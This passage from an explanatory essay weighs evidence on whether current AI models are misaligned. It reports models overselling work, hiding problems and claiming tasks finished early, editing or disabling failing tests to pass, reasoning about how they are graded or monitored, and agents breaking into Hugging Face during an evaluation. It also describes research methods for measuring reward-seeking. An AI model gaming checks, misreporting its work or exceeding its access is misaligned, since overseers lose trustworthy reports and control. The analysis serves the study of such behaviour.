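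Ryan Greenblatt was more pessimistic in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. In his experience, AIs oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They often seem to put their effort into making the result look good. This happens mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, or whose results are hard to check. He disagrees with the many people at AI companies who believe that current models sincerely try to do what they should.

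The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Nostalgebraist accepts that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming, and that how often a person sees it depends on how they use the models. Greenblatt gives AIs harder work than most people do, so he would see more of it. They disagree about why models cheat, which affects what we should predict. In the case of the failing tests, an AI with a habit of disabling tests would keep doing so after learning that a locked copy decided its score. An AI that wanted the score would instead look for a way to reach the locked copy. The habit is a nuisance that careful engineers can work around, but wanting the score becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable.

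Some evidence favours the aim. Researchers at OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning on difficult tasks went on, models reasoned more about how they would be graded or monitored. This happened in games and ability tests as well as safety tests. The researchers stress that such reasoning isn't harmful in itself. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that over the course of such training, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. In August 2026, METR also concluded that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

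Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, propose a direct way to test what a language model is trying to achieve. They start from the problem that a system can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In one well-known case, a program was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. Their test gives a language model opposite beliefs about what the graders reward and compares what it does.

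In the case of the failing tests, researchers would use training documents to teach one copy of the AI that graders care only whether the suite passes, and another that graders check for edited tests. If the first copy edits the tests in 60 percent of attempts and the second in 10 percent, beliefs about the grader account for the difference of 50 percentage points. If both edit them in 35 percent, the editing is a habit that doesn't depend on those beliefs. The first result would still be ambiguous, because a helpful assistant might treat the grader's preferences as a clue to what its makers want. Researchers could check this by having the makers ask for one thing while the grader rewards another.

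An AI can care about its score without plotting to take over. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives that training might favour, all of which produce the same behaviour in typical cases. An AI might want a high reward for the whole task, or it might only want each single action to score well. The second kind would be less likely to seize power, because it wouldn't give up anything now for a better position later. Developers couldn't tell which kind they had from the ordinary tests they run before a release.

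### What good behaviour today is worth

Most people who use these models still find them friendly and useful most of the time. This struck Shapira, who expects AI to end in disaster, when he began to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. He had thought that an AI that could do a real job would be hard to contain, so even an order to make a cup of coffee might lead it to try to optimise the universe. Claude Code did work he valued at $20,000 a month, then stopped and waited for the next instruction. He called this a slight but significant shift towards optimism.

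Byrnes, who put the probability of doom at 90 percent when pressed, didn't think language models were evidence either way about more powerful AI, which he expects to work differently. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he compares drawing conclusions about such an AI from language models to expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. Shapira suggested a comparison with planes and rockets. Both fly, but a plane stays up by pushing against the air, and Byrnes agreed that becoming an expert on planes doesn't necessarily help anyone build a rocket.

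Both men can be reasoning correctly, because how much an observation should change your mind depends on what you expected. Suppose Shapira had given 80 percent to a theory on which useful agents had only a 30 percent chance of being this obedient, and 20 percent to a theory on which they had a 90 percent chance. After seeing that they are obedient, he should lower the first theory to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57 percent

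Byrnes's theory already implied that a system trained mainly by imitation would be fairly nice. If both his theory and its rival implied a 90 percent chance that agents would be obedient, their obedience should not change his confidence in his theory.

For that reason, this evidence doesn't count against his view of brain-like AI, but the cheating of GPT-5.6 can't support it either. Any claim he makes about language models, though, must be open to evidence for or against it. If more cheating after more RLVR supports his forecast, then a model that had far more RLVR and cheated less would count against it, at least if it had easy chances to cheat unseen.

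His theory has also had little success in predicting what language models would be able to do. He told Shapira that he had never held a firm view, but that he would probably have been surprised by how powerful they became. He did offer one testable guess, which was that if he spent a year inventing a complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was.

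Good behaviour tells us most about systems similar to the one we watched, in similar situations. If a model never cheats in 300 ordinary sessions, we can be about 95 percent confident that it cheats in fewer than 1 percent of such sessions. We learn much less about what it would do on an unsupervised, week-long project. The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave ordinary safety training would have passed a test made up of conversations.

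The behaviour of today's models is useful but mixed evidence about later models trained in much the same way. It would be weak evidence about an AI that got most of its abilities from reward, even if today's models were perfectly friendly, because their friendliness came largely from a part of training that such an AI would not have. Developers could learn more from how a model changes as they add reinforcement learning. They could save copies of it at several stages and give each copy the failing tests, with the same chances to cheat unseen.

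A fall in cheating could be hard to interpret. According to The Decoder, METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because this suggested that people would catch more serious problems too. METR was warier of future models that show far fewer such faults. A model might stop editing the tests because its developers had taught it to be honest, or because it had learned which edits they look for.
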